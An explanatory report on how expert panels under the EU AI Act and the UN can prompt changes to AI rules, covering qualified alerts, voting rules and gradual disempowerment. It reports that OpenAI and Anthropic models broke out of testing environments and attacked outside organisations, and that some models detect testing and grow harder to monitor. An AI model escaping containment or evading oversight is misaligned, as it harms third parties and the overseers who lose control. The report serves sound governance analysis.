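# Scientific panels and expert alerts as triggers for revising AI rules

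## What it means for an expert warning to trigger a change in AI rules

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) reflect the threats that lawmakers knew about when they wrote them. The technology and its uses keep changing, so a law can miss newer harms even when regulators fully enforce it. Someone therefore has to notice new threats and tell the people who can rewrite the rules. Governments have given part of this task to expert bodies, which have an official role in assessing AI or advising on it but no power to make law. The main ones are the scientific panel under the European Union's AI Act, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and advise ministers or agencies.

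The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has already had a gap of this kind. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 with bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. None of them clearly covered software that makes sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed the gap in May 2026 in its first yearly review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The two nearest bans concern AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, and the Commission reasoned that an image generator does not manipulate its victims into doing anything. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, now lists a ninth ban, which applies from December 2026 and covers systems that generate such material.

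Anyone who saw those images could recognise the harm, and the victims were identifiable. A slow shift in who holds influence in a society may involve neither easily recognised harm nor identifiable victims.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over work and decisions. People could lose control of their future this way without any AI system seizing it, whereas older accounts of AI catastrophe usually involve a sudden takeover by a system that has escaped control.

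The mechanism is based on the observation that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A company needs workers, so it has to pay them and keep them reasonably content. A government needs taxes, much of which come from what people earn and spend, and enough consent to govern without constant force. People also influence institutions deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. But dependence shapes what institutions do even when nobody is trying to influence them, which makes its effect easy to overlook.

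AI makes companies and governments less dependent on people. If software can do a job, the company can manage without the worker, and if most tax revenue comes from highly automated firms, a government loses less when its citizens are poor or angry. Losing influence in one area also leads to losing it in others, since those who gain economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they consider an existential catastrophe.

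The paper uses coffee as an example. No law requires cafés to exist. They exist because many people want coffee and have wages to spend, and growers, shippers and café owners work to get a share of those wages. Suppose AI comes to do most of the paid work in a city. The cafés don't close immediately, but residents have less to spend, more of the city's money passes between automated businesses, and a landlord can get more rent from a server room than from a café. The residents' wishes come to count for less, though no official or company decided that they should.

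It is unclear how likely any of this is. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of the paper, *Position* (2025), as a position paper, a format for arguments more than for experimental results. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in such scenarios, points to their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalls or institutions adapt, the process may stop early or stay within a few sectors. The existential claim would then be much weaker, but the case for monitoring would be less affected, because lawmakers would want to know about a lasting loss of influence in one sector even if humanity as a whole were in no danger.

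The process may also leave regulators with nobody to investigate. A thousand firms could hand their customer service to AI agents in the same year without any of them breaking a rule.

### Who does what in the EU

The European Commission proposes EU laws and oversees their application. Within the Commission, the AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, advises on how to apply the AI Act. The elected European Parliament debates, amends and votes on the Commission's proposals. The Council, made up of national ministers, has to agree with Parliament before most EU laws can pass or change.

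The list of banned practices is part of the Act's main text, so it can be changed only by new legislation passed by Parliament and the Council. The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as CV-sorting software for recruitment, which it places under strict duties but does not ban. The Commission can add uses to that list through a delegated act, but only within areas the law already names. A delegated act changes specified details of an EU law, and Parliament or the Council can block it.

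### What experts can hand to a government

"Warning" is a loose word for several kinds of document, and they differ a good deal in what they can set in motion.

A formal alert is a notice established by law, which sets the grounds for sending it and who receives it. The Commission appointed the 60 independent experts on the EU scientific panel on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a general-purpose model. To do so, it needs reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the AI Act's category of models with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

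In a scientific assessment, experts review what researchers know about a whole subject. The UN panel published its first assessment, a preliminary report with findings in seven domains, in July 2026 (UN News, *‘The science is here’*, 2026). The United Nations has announced that regular assessments and shorter thematic briefs will follow. An assessment of this kind contains no accusations against companies and no deadlines for regulators. Any influence it has comes from changing what governments treat as established, which is slow and hard to trace.

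A test result measures how one model performs under stated conditions, for instance what share of a set of hacking tasks it completes without help. AI safety institutes produce such results, and experts from the EU panel may carry out evaluations too. The number can be quite precise, but a government still has to decide how high is too high, and it has to trust whoever ran the test. The AI Office held a workshop on this question of trust and reported on it in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Test results are also of limited use for gradual disempowerment, because a laboratory test of a single model reveals little about what happens once half the offices in a country rely on it.

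In a policy recommendation, experts advise a course of action as well as presenting evidence. Two groups that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued a joint statement of this kind on 16 November 2026. *The next phase of artificial intelligence* argues that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that regulation should evolve with the technology. It calls for stronger testing and human oversight for deployments that are hard to reverse. It also says that AI is creating "new forms of societal and strategic dependency", a concern close to gradual disempowerment. Unlike a qualified alert, which concerns a model, this advice concerns the design of the law.

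The same finding can appear in more than one of these forms, with quite different consequences. For example, a bad test result could support a formal alert and, a year later, appear as a paragraph in a scientific assessment.

### Enforcement triggers and revision triggers

A trigger is an event that requires or allows an authority, by law or settled practice, to take a defined next step. An enforcement trigger starts the application of existing rules to a particular company or model, while a revision trigger starts a change to the rules themselves.

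The EU had its first prominent enforcement case in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information. The Commission reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a notice of 25 November 2026, that the scientific panel had contributed questions to those requests. The companies had to account for every instance in which a model breached containment, and say whether the EU was affected and what they had since changed in their safety practices. The incidents triggered the enforcement, and the panel then helped with the requests.

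A qualified alert can start the same kind of process. Under Article 90, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert, so the alert allows an investigation without requiring one. Those powers include demanding documents, evaluating the model and requesting corrective measures. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, an open letter from civil society groups calls for the full range of steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). None of these steps would change the text of the AI Act.

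The clearest example of a revision trigger is the yearly review that recorded the gap on sexual deepfakes. Article 112 of the AI Act obliges the Commission to assess once a year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need amending, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. It must also propose amendments "if necessary". The review follows a fixed schedule whether or not experts have issued a warning, and even a grave warning does not oblige the Commission to hold it early.

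A revision trigger can operate on schedule without being the reason a rule changes. The review should not be credited with the ninth ban, because the ban came in through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025, six months before it delivered the review. The Commission put the gap on record, but the law that closed it was already under negotiation.

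Enforcement can lead to revision when an investigation reveals that the existing rules don't cover the problem. The hacking incidents raised this possibility almost at once. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts over whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it doesn't, even a well-argued alert about such a model would fail because of that gap, and somebody would have to turn the failed case into a proposal for new law. Article 112 allows this but doesn't arrange for it to happen. The Commission must take account of findings from the AI Board, Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources", and the scientific panel would have to qualify under that last phrase.

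### The argument in four premises

The hope is that expert bodies will notice people gradually losing influence to AI and will get lawmakers to respond in time. As an argument, it rests on four premises:

1. New forms of disempowerment leave signs that experts can detect early enough.
2. An expert body has the mandate and the access to report those signs.
3. The report reaches someone who can change the rule.
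4. That person or institution acts in time.

The conclusion depends on all four conditions holding. If, for illustration, each had an independent 70% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). In reality they are not independent, since an unmistakable sign makes a quick response more likely, and a body with good access to companies will detect more. Still, even when each condition is plausible, all four together can be much less likely to hold than any one alone.

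If the chain broke, expert bodies would not be the reason AI rules adapted, and governments would be wrong to rely on them to prompt changes. The rules could still adapt, because journalists, courts and angry voters can get laws changed without an official panel.

There is reason to doubt each step. Kulveit and colleagues call for metrics and early-warning indicators, but they accept that the harms may be hard to recognise in advance. The EU panel's mandate may not cover gradual disempowerment. A qualified alert has to be about a general-purpose model, while gradual disempowerment would come from many organisations adopting many models, most of them working as intended. Of the subjects the European Commission says the panel is starting work on, "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks" looks like the closest fit, but it is a loose one. A qualified alert also goes to the AI Office,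 which cannot add a banned practice to the Act.

Lawmakers' willingness to act may be the most difficult part, because gradual disempowerment would affect lawmakers too. Parliaments respond to the public partly because they depend on it. If AI weakens that dependence, parliaments become less responsive as the warning becomes more urgent. If experts wait for conclusive evidence, the legislature that receives it may have less reason to act.

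How early a warning must come therefore depends on how long a response takes. The ninth ban applies a little over a year after the Commission proposed the package that carried it, even though the harm had visible victims and lawmakers already had a bill to which they could add the ban. If lawmakers needed three years to respond to a slow loss of influence, experts would have to identify it at least three years before it became irreversible, when the evidence would probably still look like ordinary automation.

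## The qualified alert under the EU AI Act

Article 90 of the AI Act lets the EU's scientific panel send a qualified alert, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out most of the procedure. An implementing regulation fills in the practical details of an EU law and cannot change the law itself. This one covers the panel's membership, votes, access to company documents and travel expenses. It also gives the AI Office two weeks to deal with an alert, but the Office can pause the deadline by asking for more information, and it can meet the deadline by closing the alert.

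### What an alert has to show

The European Commission's online text of *Article 90* requires an alert to be based on reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Article 51 conditions for systemic risk.

The standard of proof is low. The panel needs a reason for its suspicion but doesn't have to show that anyone has been harmed. It does have to describe a concrete and identifiable risk, and unease about where the technology is heading would hardly qualify. A finding that one model gives usable instructions for attacking hospital networks probably would, as long as the danger wasn't confined to one or two hospitals in one country.

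The second ground concerns classification. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the category based on factors such as its number of parameters, the size of its training data and its number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

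Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 60% of the threshold, and the model is as capable as others that needed five times as many. The presumption doesn't apply, so the model may stay outside the category until somebody points out what it can do. The panel could do that with an alert on the second ground, and its members are well placed to notice such a case because many of them compare models' abilities for a living.

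The alert can be short. Article 90(3) requires the panel to give reasons, describe the relevant facts and identify the model provider's point of contact. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. It doesn't have to include test results or quantify the risk.

The contact requirement shows that the drafters had in mind one model from one company. It refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", although the first ground for an alert covers any general-purpose model. An alert about people's growing dependence on AI in general would still have to name a provider, and it would be hard to say which one.

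Such an alert would also have to fit the Commission's idea of a systemic risk. When enforcement began, the Commission's examples were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Gradual disempowerment is not among them. An expert raising it would have to present it as manipulation or a threat to rights, and a slow loss of bargaining power at work is not obviously either.

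### The 60 experts

Panel members serve renewable two-year terms. The implementing regulation reserves at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 out of 60, for nationals of countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). No country in that group may have more than three members, and each should have at least one if a suitable candidate applies. On the European Commission's published list, 11 members are nationals of other countries, including Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

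Most members work at universities. The others come from independent research, civil society or organisations with links to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, is also a member.

The Commission lists the members' fields as model capability evaluation, risk assessment methods, technical safeguards, misuse, cyber offence, the cybersecurity of AI companies, emergent systemic risks and the measurement of computing power. These skills are well suited to judging whether a model is dangerous, but less suited to judging whether a society is becoming dependent on AI, since the list includes neither economics nor political science. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to appoint people with expertise in the "impacts" of AI and in fundamental rights,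 so a future panel could have a different balance.

During their term, panel members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Each member must declare any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising, including those arising from the circumstances of close relatives, and keep the declaration up to date. The Commission publishes the declarations, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules. People who used to work at an AI company may still serve. Excluding former employees would make the panel look more independent, but it would also rule out some of the few people who have seen how these companies test their models.

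Even if its members are independent of the companies, the panel depends on the authority it is supposed to alert. The Commission appoints the members and decides whether to renew their terms. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the panel's secretariat. The panel can adopt rules of procedure only on the secretariat's proposal and with its agreement. This should usually do little harm, since an alert is a complaint about a company's model and the Office may welcome it. It is more awkward when an alert implies that the Office has missed something.

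The pay rules also favour the Office's priorities. Under Article 9 of the implementing regulation, members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, and only as a rapporteur, who leads the work, or a contributor, who assists. Article 7 allows members to start preparing an alert on their own initiative at any time, but without pay. Academics are used to unpaid work, and a member who believed that a model was about to cause a disaster would presumably act anyway. The lack of pay matters more for slow problems, where a member would need to spend months collecting evidence that may never lead to an alert.

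### Collecting evidence and 31 votes

Members can draw on published research and their own tests. If three or more members ask for a hearing with companies, researchers or civil society groups, the chair may request one from the secretariat. The secretariat must then publish the hearing's participants and conclusions.

Under Articles 15 to 17 of the Commission's implementing regulation, the scientific panel has to go through the AI Office to get documents from an AI company, because it has no power to demand them itself. Only a rapporteur can make the request, and at least a third of the panel's members must authorise it (20 on a panel of 60). The rapporteur must show that the panel can't do its task without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The Office then has two weeks to decide, weighing the panel's need against the company's trade secrets. If the Office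 agrees, the Commission can send the company a formal request.

The rapporteur's role creates a difficulty for alerts that members start themselves, because the panel doesn't choose its rapporteurs. Article 7 gives the choice to the Commission, in consultation with the chair, while Article 15 attributes it to the secretariat. Either way, a member who begins work on an alert has no right to be rapporteur, and without a rapporteur nobody can ask for company documents. The Commission may well appoint one whenever members want to pursue an alert, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

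Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the company's answer, and only for a limited time. The regulation normally provides for two contributors, so three of the panel's 60 members would see the answer.

An alert then needs the votes of a simple majority of all the panel's members, not only of those who vote, which means 31 out of 60. If 45 members voted 30 to 15 in favour, the alert would fail despite having two-thirds of the votes. When members stay away because of a conflict of interest, a larger share of the others must vote in favour. With ten members absent, 31 votes is 62% of the remaining 50.

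Even if all three people with access to the documents vote for the alert, they also need the votes of 28 colleagues who haven't seen the documents. Those colleagues will often lack the relevant expertise too. A member who studies biological weapons may have only a few peers on the panel who can check the argument in detail, and the rest will have to decide how much to trust that member.

The Commission requires a majority because an alert can have serious consequences for a company, which is a fair reason. A published accusation from a panel of leading scientists could drive away a company's customers long before anyone established whether it was right. The requirement also protects the panel, whose alerts would soon be taken less seriously if five members could send one every week. The drawback is mainly that thirty-one experts will take longer to agree on a new danger than on one they already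 know how to measure, although early warnings are most useful for new dangers.

The panel's rules of procedure could make alerts easier to adopt. The implementing regulation requires these rules to cover voting by "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. If the panel used this method for alerts, a determined group could get one adopted while most members were busy with other work. But that alert would carry less weight with the Office, because nobody could tell how many members had read it.

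### Two weeks at the AI Office

The panel can submit, correct or withdraw an alert through a secure online interface. Under Article 19 of the implementing regulation, the Office has two weeks from the day the alert is complete to evaluate it and decide whether to use any of its powers over the company. If the Office asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel has supplied it.

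Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March. On 10 March the Office asks for the raw results of a test, and the panel provides them on 24 March. The deadline is now 7 April, 37 days after the alert. The regulation does not limit the number of such requests, so the Office could deliberately delay for a long time without missing a deadline, although it would usually make a request because it needed the information.

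The deadline applies only to the decision on whether to start an investigation. Any investigation that follows can take as long as necessary.

If the Office decides against using its powers, it must close the alert, but it doesn't have to tell the panel why. The same regulation requires reasons when the Office turns down other requests, so the omission looks like either a deliberate choice or an odd oversight.

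| What reaches the AI Office | Time limit once complete | Must the Office explain a refusal? | Must it tell the AI Board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national authority asks for the panel's help | Two weeks | Yes | No |
| The panel asks for company information | Two weeks | Yes | Yes, in regular reports |
| The panel sends a qualified alert | Two weeks | No | Only if it takes action |

The panel has a stronger right to an explanation when the Office denies it a document than when the Office dismisses its warning. Member states may not hear of the dismissal, since the Office has to inform the AI Board only when it is about to act.

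The public may not hear of an alert. Article 12 of the implementing regulation lists what the secretariat must publish, including members' names, the rules of procedure and the panel's opinions and recommendations, but it doesn't mention alerts. An alert is arguably a kind of opinion, since alerting the Office is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68 of the AI Act. Even then, the secretariat could withhold anything that would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's "strategic interests". Members who disagreed with the closure of an alert could complain in general terms, but they have signed a declaration of confidentiality and would risk dismissal if they disclosed what a company had told them.

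The Office might hesitate to close an alert that more than 30 well-known scientists had voted for, because it will need their help again and news of a rift could get out. The panel can also send a new alert if it finds new facts. The strength of this informal pressure will depend on the people involved, which is the main argument for a legal duty to give reasons.

### What can follow an alert

If the Office acts, it can begin by having the Commission request documents and information from the company under Article 91. The Commission can also evaluate the model under Article 92, and it may appoint panel members to carry out the tests. Once the Office has decided on a measure, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on it.

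Article 93 contains the strongest powers. The Commission can ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or even restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. A company that breaks the rules also faces a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Because the fine is for the breach, a company that was the subject of a mistaken alert would only have to answer questions.

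An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk under Article 52. Designation would be the natural outcome for the efficient model below the threshold in the earlier example. The company would then have to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against theft and attack, as Article 55 requires.

A qualified alert can lead the Commission to designate a model or even remove it from the market, but neither step amends the law. Designation moves a model into an existing category. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act, but an alert doesn't oblige it to consider doing so. An alert may also be used as evidence in a later review of the Act under Article 112.

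If the panel is right about a danger that the law doesn't cover, the Office has nothing to enforce. It would then close the alert under Article 19, and the file would look the same as if the Office had found the alert unconvincing.

The Commission can take each of these steps without an alert. It may learn of a problem from a company, a journalist or its own staff, and it has a confidential reporting tool for whistleblowers, according to McNeil. An alert is therefore most useful when the Office doesn't know about a risk, or knows about it but hasn't acted. In the second case, the alert forces a decision, even if nobody outside learns what it was.

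### The first test

The panel had incidents to consider almost immediately. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated the OpenAI case as a warning about control over AI agents in general, and wrote that stopping the incident was no assurance that people could reliably control such agents.

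The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August. The Commission first used them later that month, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, citing the Commission). The scientific panel had existed since June, but nothing suggests that it prompted the demand.

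OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the Office documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. So by mid-October enforcement had already been triggered in both cases without an alert.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology. It discussed the incidents and two technical developments that could make future incidents harder to handle. These were monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one question was whether their models run in environments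 they can't break out of.

After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. The panel had monitorability on its agenda a few weeks earlier. The Commission hasn't identified which questions came from the panel, but the one about monitoring could plausibly have. If so, it is the clearest sign of the experts' influence on the case, because asking whether engineers can still follow their own models' behaviour requires some knowledge of how the technology is changing, while any regulator could have asked a general question about security practices.

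The panel's chair and vice-chair met the AI Board and the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents industry, civil society and academia, in mid-November to discuss how the bodies could work together. On 23 November, 25 weeks after its members were appointed, the panel held its second regular meeting and its first in person. Members could propose topics for future work, and they spent the afternoon defining the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, weapons-related risks, and loss of control. A new body with 60 part-time members needs time to organise itself, but it is unlikely to be the first to notice a problem while it is still deciding what to study.

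The panel has most likely never sent a qualified alert. Neither the European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, nor the Commission's notice of 25 November mentions one. The notice highlights the panel's contribution to the requests, so it would probably also have mentioned the first use of the panel's best-known power. The omission doesn't quite prove that there has been no alert, because the implementing regulation doesn't clearly require anyone to announce one.

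An alert would have achieved little in these cases anyway. If the panel had sent one at its October meeting, the Office would have had until 23 October to decide whether to take a measure. A request for information counts as a measure, and the Office was already making such requests. The panel seems to have done reasonably well as an adviser in the autumn of 2026, but its usefulness in warning of incidents is still unknown because the companies reported both incidents themselves.

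In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Models that are still in testing

A formal investigation would have to address whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. Both companies' models escaped during tests, and Constantin reports that some lawyers conclude the Act does not cover the incidents.

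The exclusion's exception for testing in real-world conditions looks like weak support for the Commission. The Act uses that phrase for trials in which a company deliberately takes a system out of the laboratory to see how well it does its intended job. The models did reach the real world, but their break-in at Hugging Face was not part of any such trial.

It has a better argument under Article 55. Companies that provide models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the development, sale or use of those models. It would be odd for the law to require a company to manage development risks but ignore its failure to do so. People familiar with the Commission's preparations similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

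Much may depend on which model escaped and when. If the model was already on the EU market, its provider had duties under Article 55 at the time and would struggle to invoke an exclusion for activity before market release. If the company hadn't released it, the Commission would need to show that duties tied to the company's other models, or to the later release of this one, covered the test. The wording supports arguments on both sides. The Commission has yet to open a formal case, so no EU court has had a decision to review.

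Article 90 refers to general-purpose models without requiring that they be on sale, so the panel could presumably warn about a model that a company was still testing. That would be the best time for a warning, because nobody would depend on the model yet and the company could still change it easily. But if Article 2(8) takes the model outside the Act, the AI Office could not use its powers in response until the company released the model.

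### Whether the rules or the enforcers are the problem

Virkkunen believes the EU has the law it needs. In June, before the incidents became public, she saw no need to update the Act for AI agents, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The incidents don't seem to have changed her mind. On the day of the panel's special meeting, she told an interviewer that Europe was "well equipped" and that the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of very capable models, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

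Some members of the European Parliament disagree. In a committee debate in May about the security risks of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, they warned that the EU lacked a sufficient regulatory framework and called on the Commission to take urgent action, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The debate took place before the Office had its powers, so it provides little evidence of how well those powers work. The dispute over Article 2(8) has since strengthened the MEPs' case. If models can break into outside organisations and the law turns out not to apply because the companies were still testing them, the rules have a gap.

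Virkkunen's confidence could make such a gap harder to close. If the Commission is about to argue that the Act covers models in testing, it has a good reason not to propose an amendment saying so, because the companies' lawyers would cite the proposal as an admission that the current text falls short. The Commission might therefore wait for a ruling, which could take years. Until then, it would have a legal interest in denying the gap, even if experts warned that the gap was obvious.

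Other critics object less to the law than to the means of enforcing it. In their open letter to EU leaders, civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves. They call for the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in tests, as Uuk reports. This matters for alerts because a company that understated its computing power could keep a model below the 10²⁵ threshold on paper. The panel might suspect this from the model's abilities, but it would have to go through the Office to see any records, which the company itself would have produced.

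The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, Virkkunen confirmed in a parliamentary reply (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. At the end of July, the Commission announced another 38 people for the Office. Few governments have as many people working on the supervision of AI models. But the safety unit was smaller than the panel that advises it, and it has to follow every major developer that sells to Europeans.

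The charge of slowness is harder to judge. The Office promptly used its powers in the month it got them, but more than four months after Anthropic's disclosure, the Commission was still assessing replies and had not opened a formal case. That pace is ordinary for a case that could end in a very large fine, where a careless step could lead a court to annul the decision, but it is poor for containing a risk if the same companies are testing more capable models in the meantime.

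Limited staff would also affect how the Office responds to its first qualified alert. Two weeks is too short for a small team to evaluate a frontier model, so the realistic choices would be to close the alert, ask the panel for more information or send questions to the company. Sending questions is probably the most attractive choice, because it counts as acting on the alert, takes little work and leaves the next move to the company.

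## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The reports of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI set out what researchers know, where they disagree and what they have yet to study. They go to every government, but no government has to respond. By contrast, the AI Office has two weeks to respond to a qualified alert, which concerns a single model.

The panel must report to governments every year, whether or not anyone suspects a company of anything, and it can describe a trend that no single firm caused. Its assessments should therefore work better than alerts for gradual disempowerment. But the AI Office has to make a decision to dismiss an alert, whereas a government can ignore an assessment without deciding anything.

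### What resolution 79/325 asks for

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution asks for one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which must be based on existing research. It gives the panel no right to demand documents from companies or test their models, so the panel will usually learn of a danger after someone else has published something about it.

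The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel may write that nobody can reliably supervise AI agents, but it may not tell governments to ban them. In practice the distinction is unclear. In its first report, the panel writes that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems behind it, which reads like advice.

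Between annual reports, the panel can publish thematic briefs as it "deems necessary". These are its fastest instrument, because the resolution sets no threshold for writing one and requires no one's permission. The panel can also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Up to twice a year, its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly and hear governments' views. At one such session, on 19 June 2026, the EU (2026) said it looked forward to the panel's first report.

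The resolution excludes military AI. This leaves out whether a government that can fight with machines still needs its citizens' consent as much as before, a question that matters for gradual disempowerment.

The panel's future isn't secure either. In the session that begins in September 2027, the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the panel, and may reconsider the panel's terms of reference. The panel could be tracking slow changes over decades, but it may have to justify its existence after one or two full reports.

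### The members and the vote

Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel's 40 seats, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, then recommended a list to the General Assembly. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the United States and China each have two. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara (2026). They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

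The Assembly had passed the resolution without a vote, but the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. In the UN's record of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American representative calls the panel and its associated dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and said it should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

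Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote and argued that well-governed AI could improve public services, health care and education. Spain replied that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone. Other supporters attached conditions. The United Kingdom asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted them to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a core issue.

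The American objection overstates the panel's power, since the panel can't regulate anything. It is more reasonable as a prediction about how others will use the panel's work. A body that tells every government that safeguards are inadequate makes regulation easier to argue for, and Guterres used the first report to argue for it. The vote matters for the panel's warnings because most of the leading AI companies are American, and the government with the most direct power over them has rejected the panel's role in principle.

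The members' independence is also in dispute. The resolution requires them to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but unlike the EU's rules, it doesn't bar people who work for AI companies. Ukraine abstained, citing links between the member Russia had nominated and a state-owned bank. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The allegation gives a government that dislikes a finding a reason to dismiss it, even though it doesn't show that any finding is wrong.

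Stricter rules would also have drawbacks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a "fragile equilibrium" in such bodies. Governments need assessments that take political realities into account, while scientists need enough freedom from politics for their work to be credible. A panel of 40 academics from six rich countries might look less political, but fewer governments would see its report as meant for them.

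### Three months of work

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its Preliminary Report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports holding a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The members reviewed published research and ran no experiments. The fast pace led to some small errors. The list of 386 references contains a few duplicates, and the executive summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while the economics chapter uses 1940.

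The report opens with the case for independent assessment and eight findings that cut across subjects. It then covers seven domains, from AI science to governance, and closes with a list of gaps in the evidence. The report represents "a broad consensus", and the panel doesn't expect every member to endorse every point. Unlike the UN's climate panel, the AI panel doesn't assign confidence levels to its findings, so readers have to judge their strength from the wording and the studies behind them.

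The panel's central claim, which it states firmly, is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Its reasons are that companies design most of the safety tests they have to pass, that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share, and that some models can tell when they are being tested. The panel is equally firm that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems.

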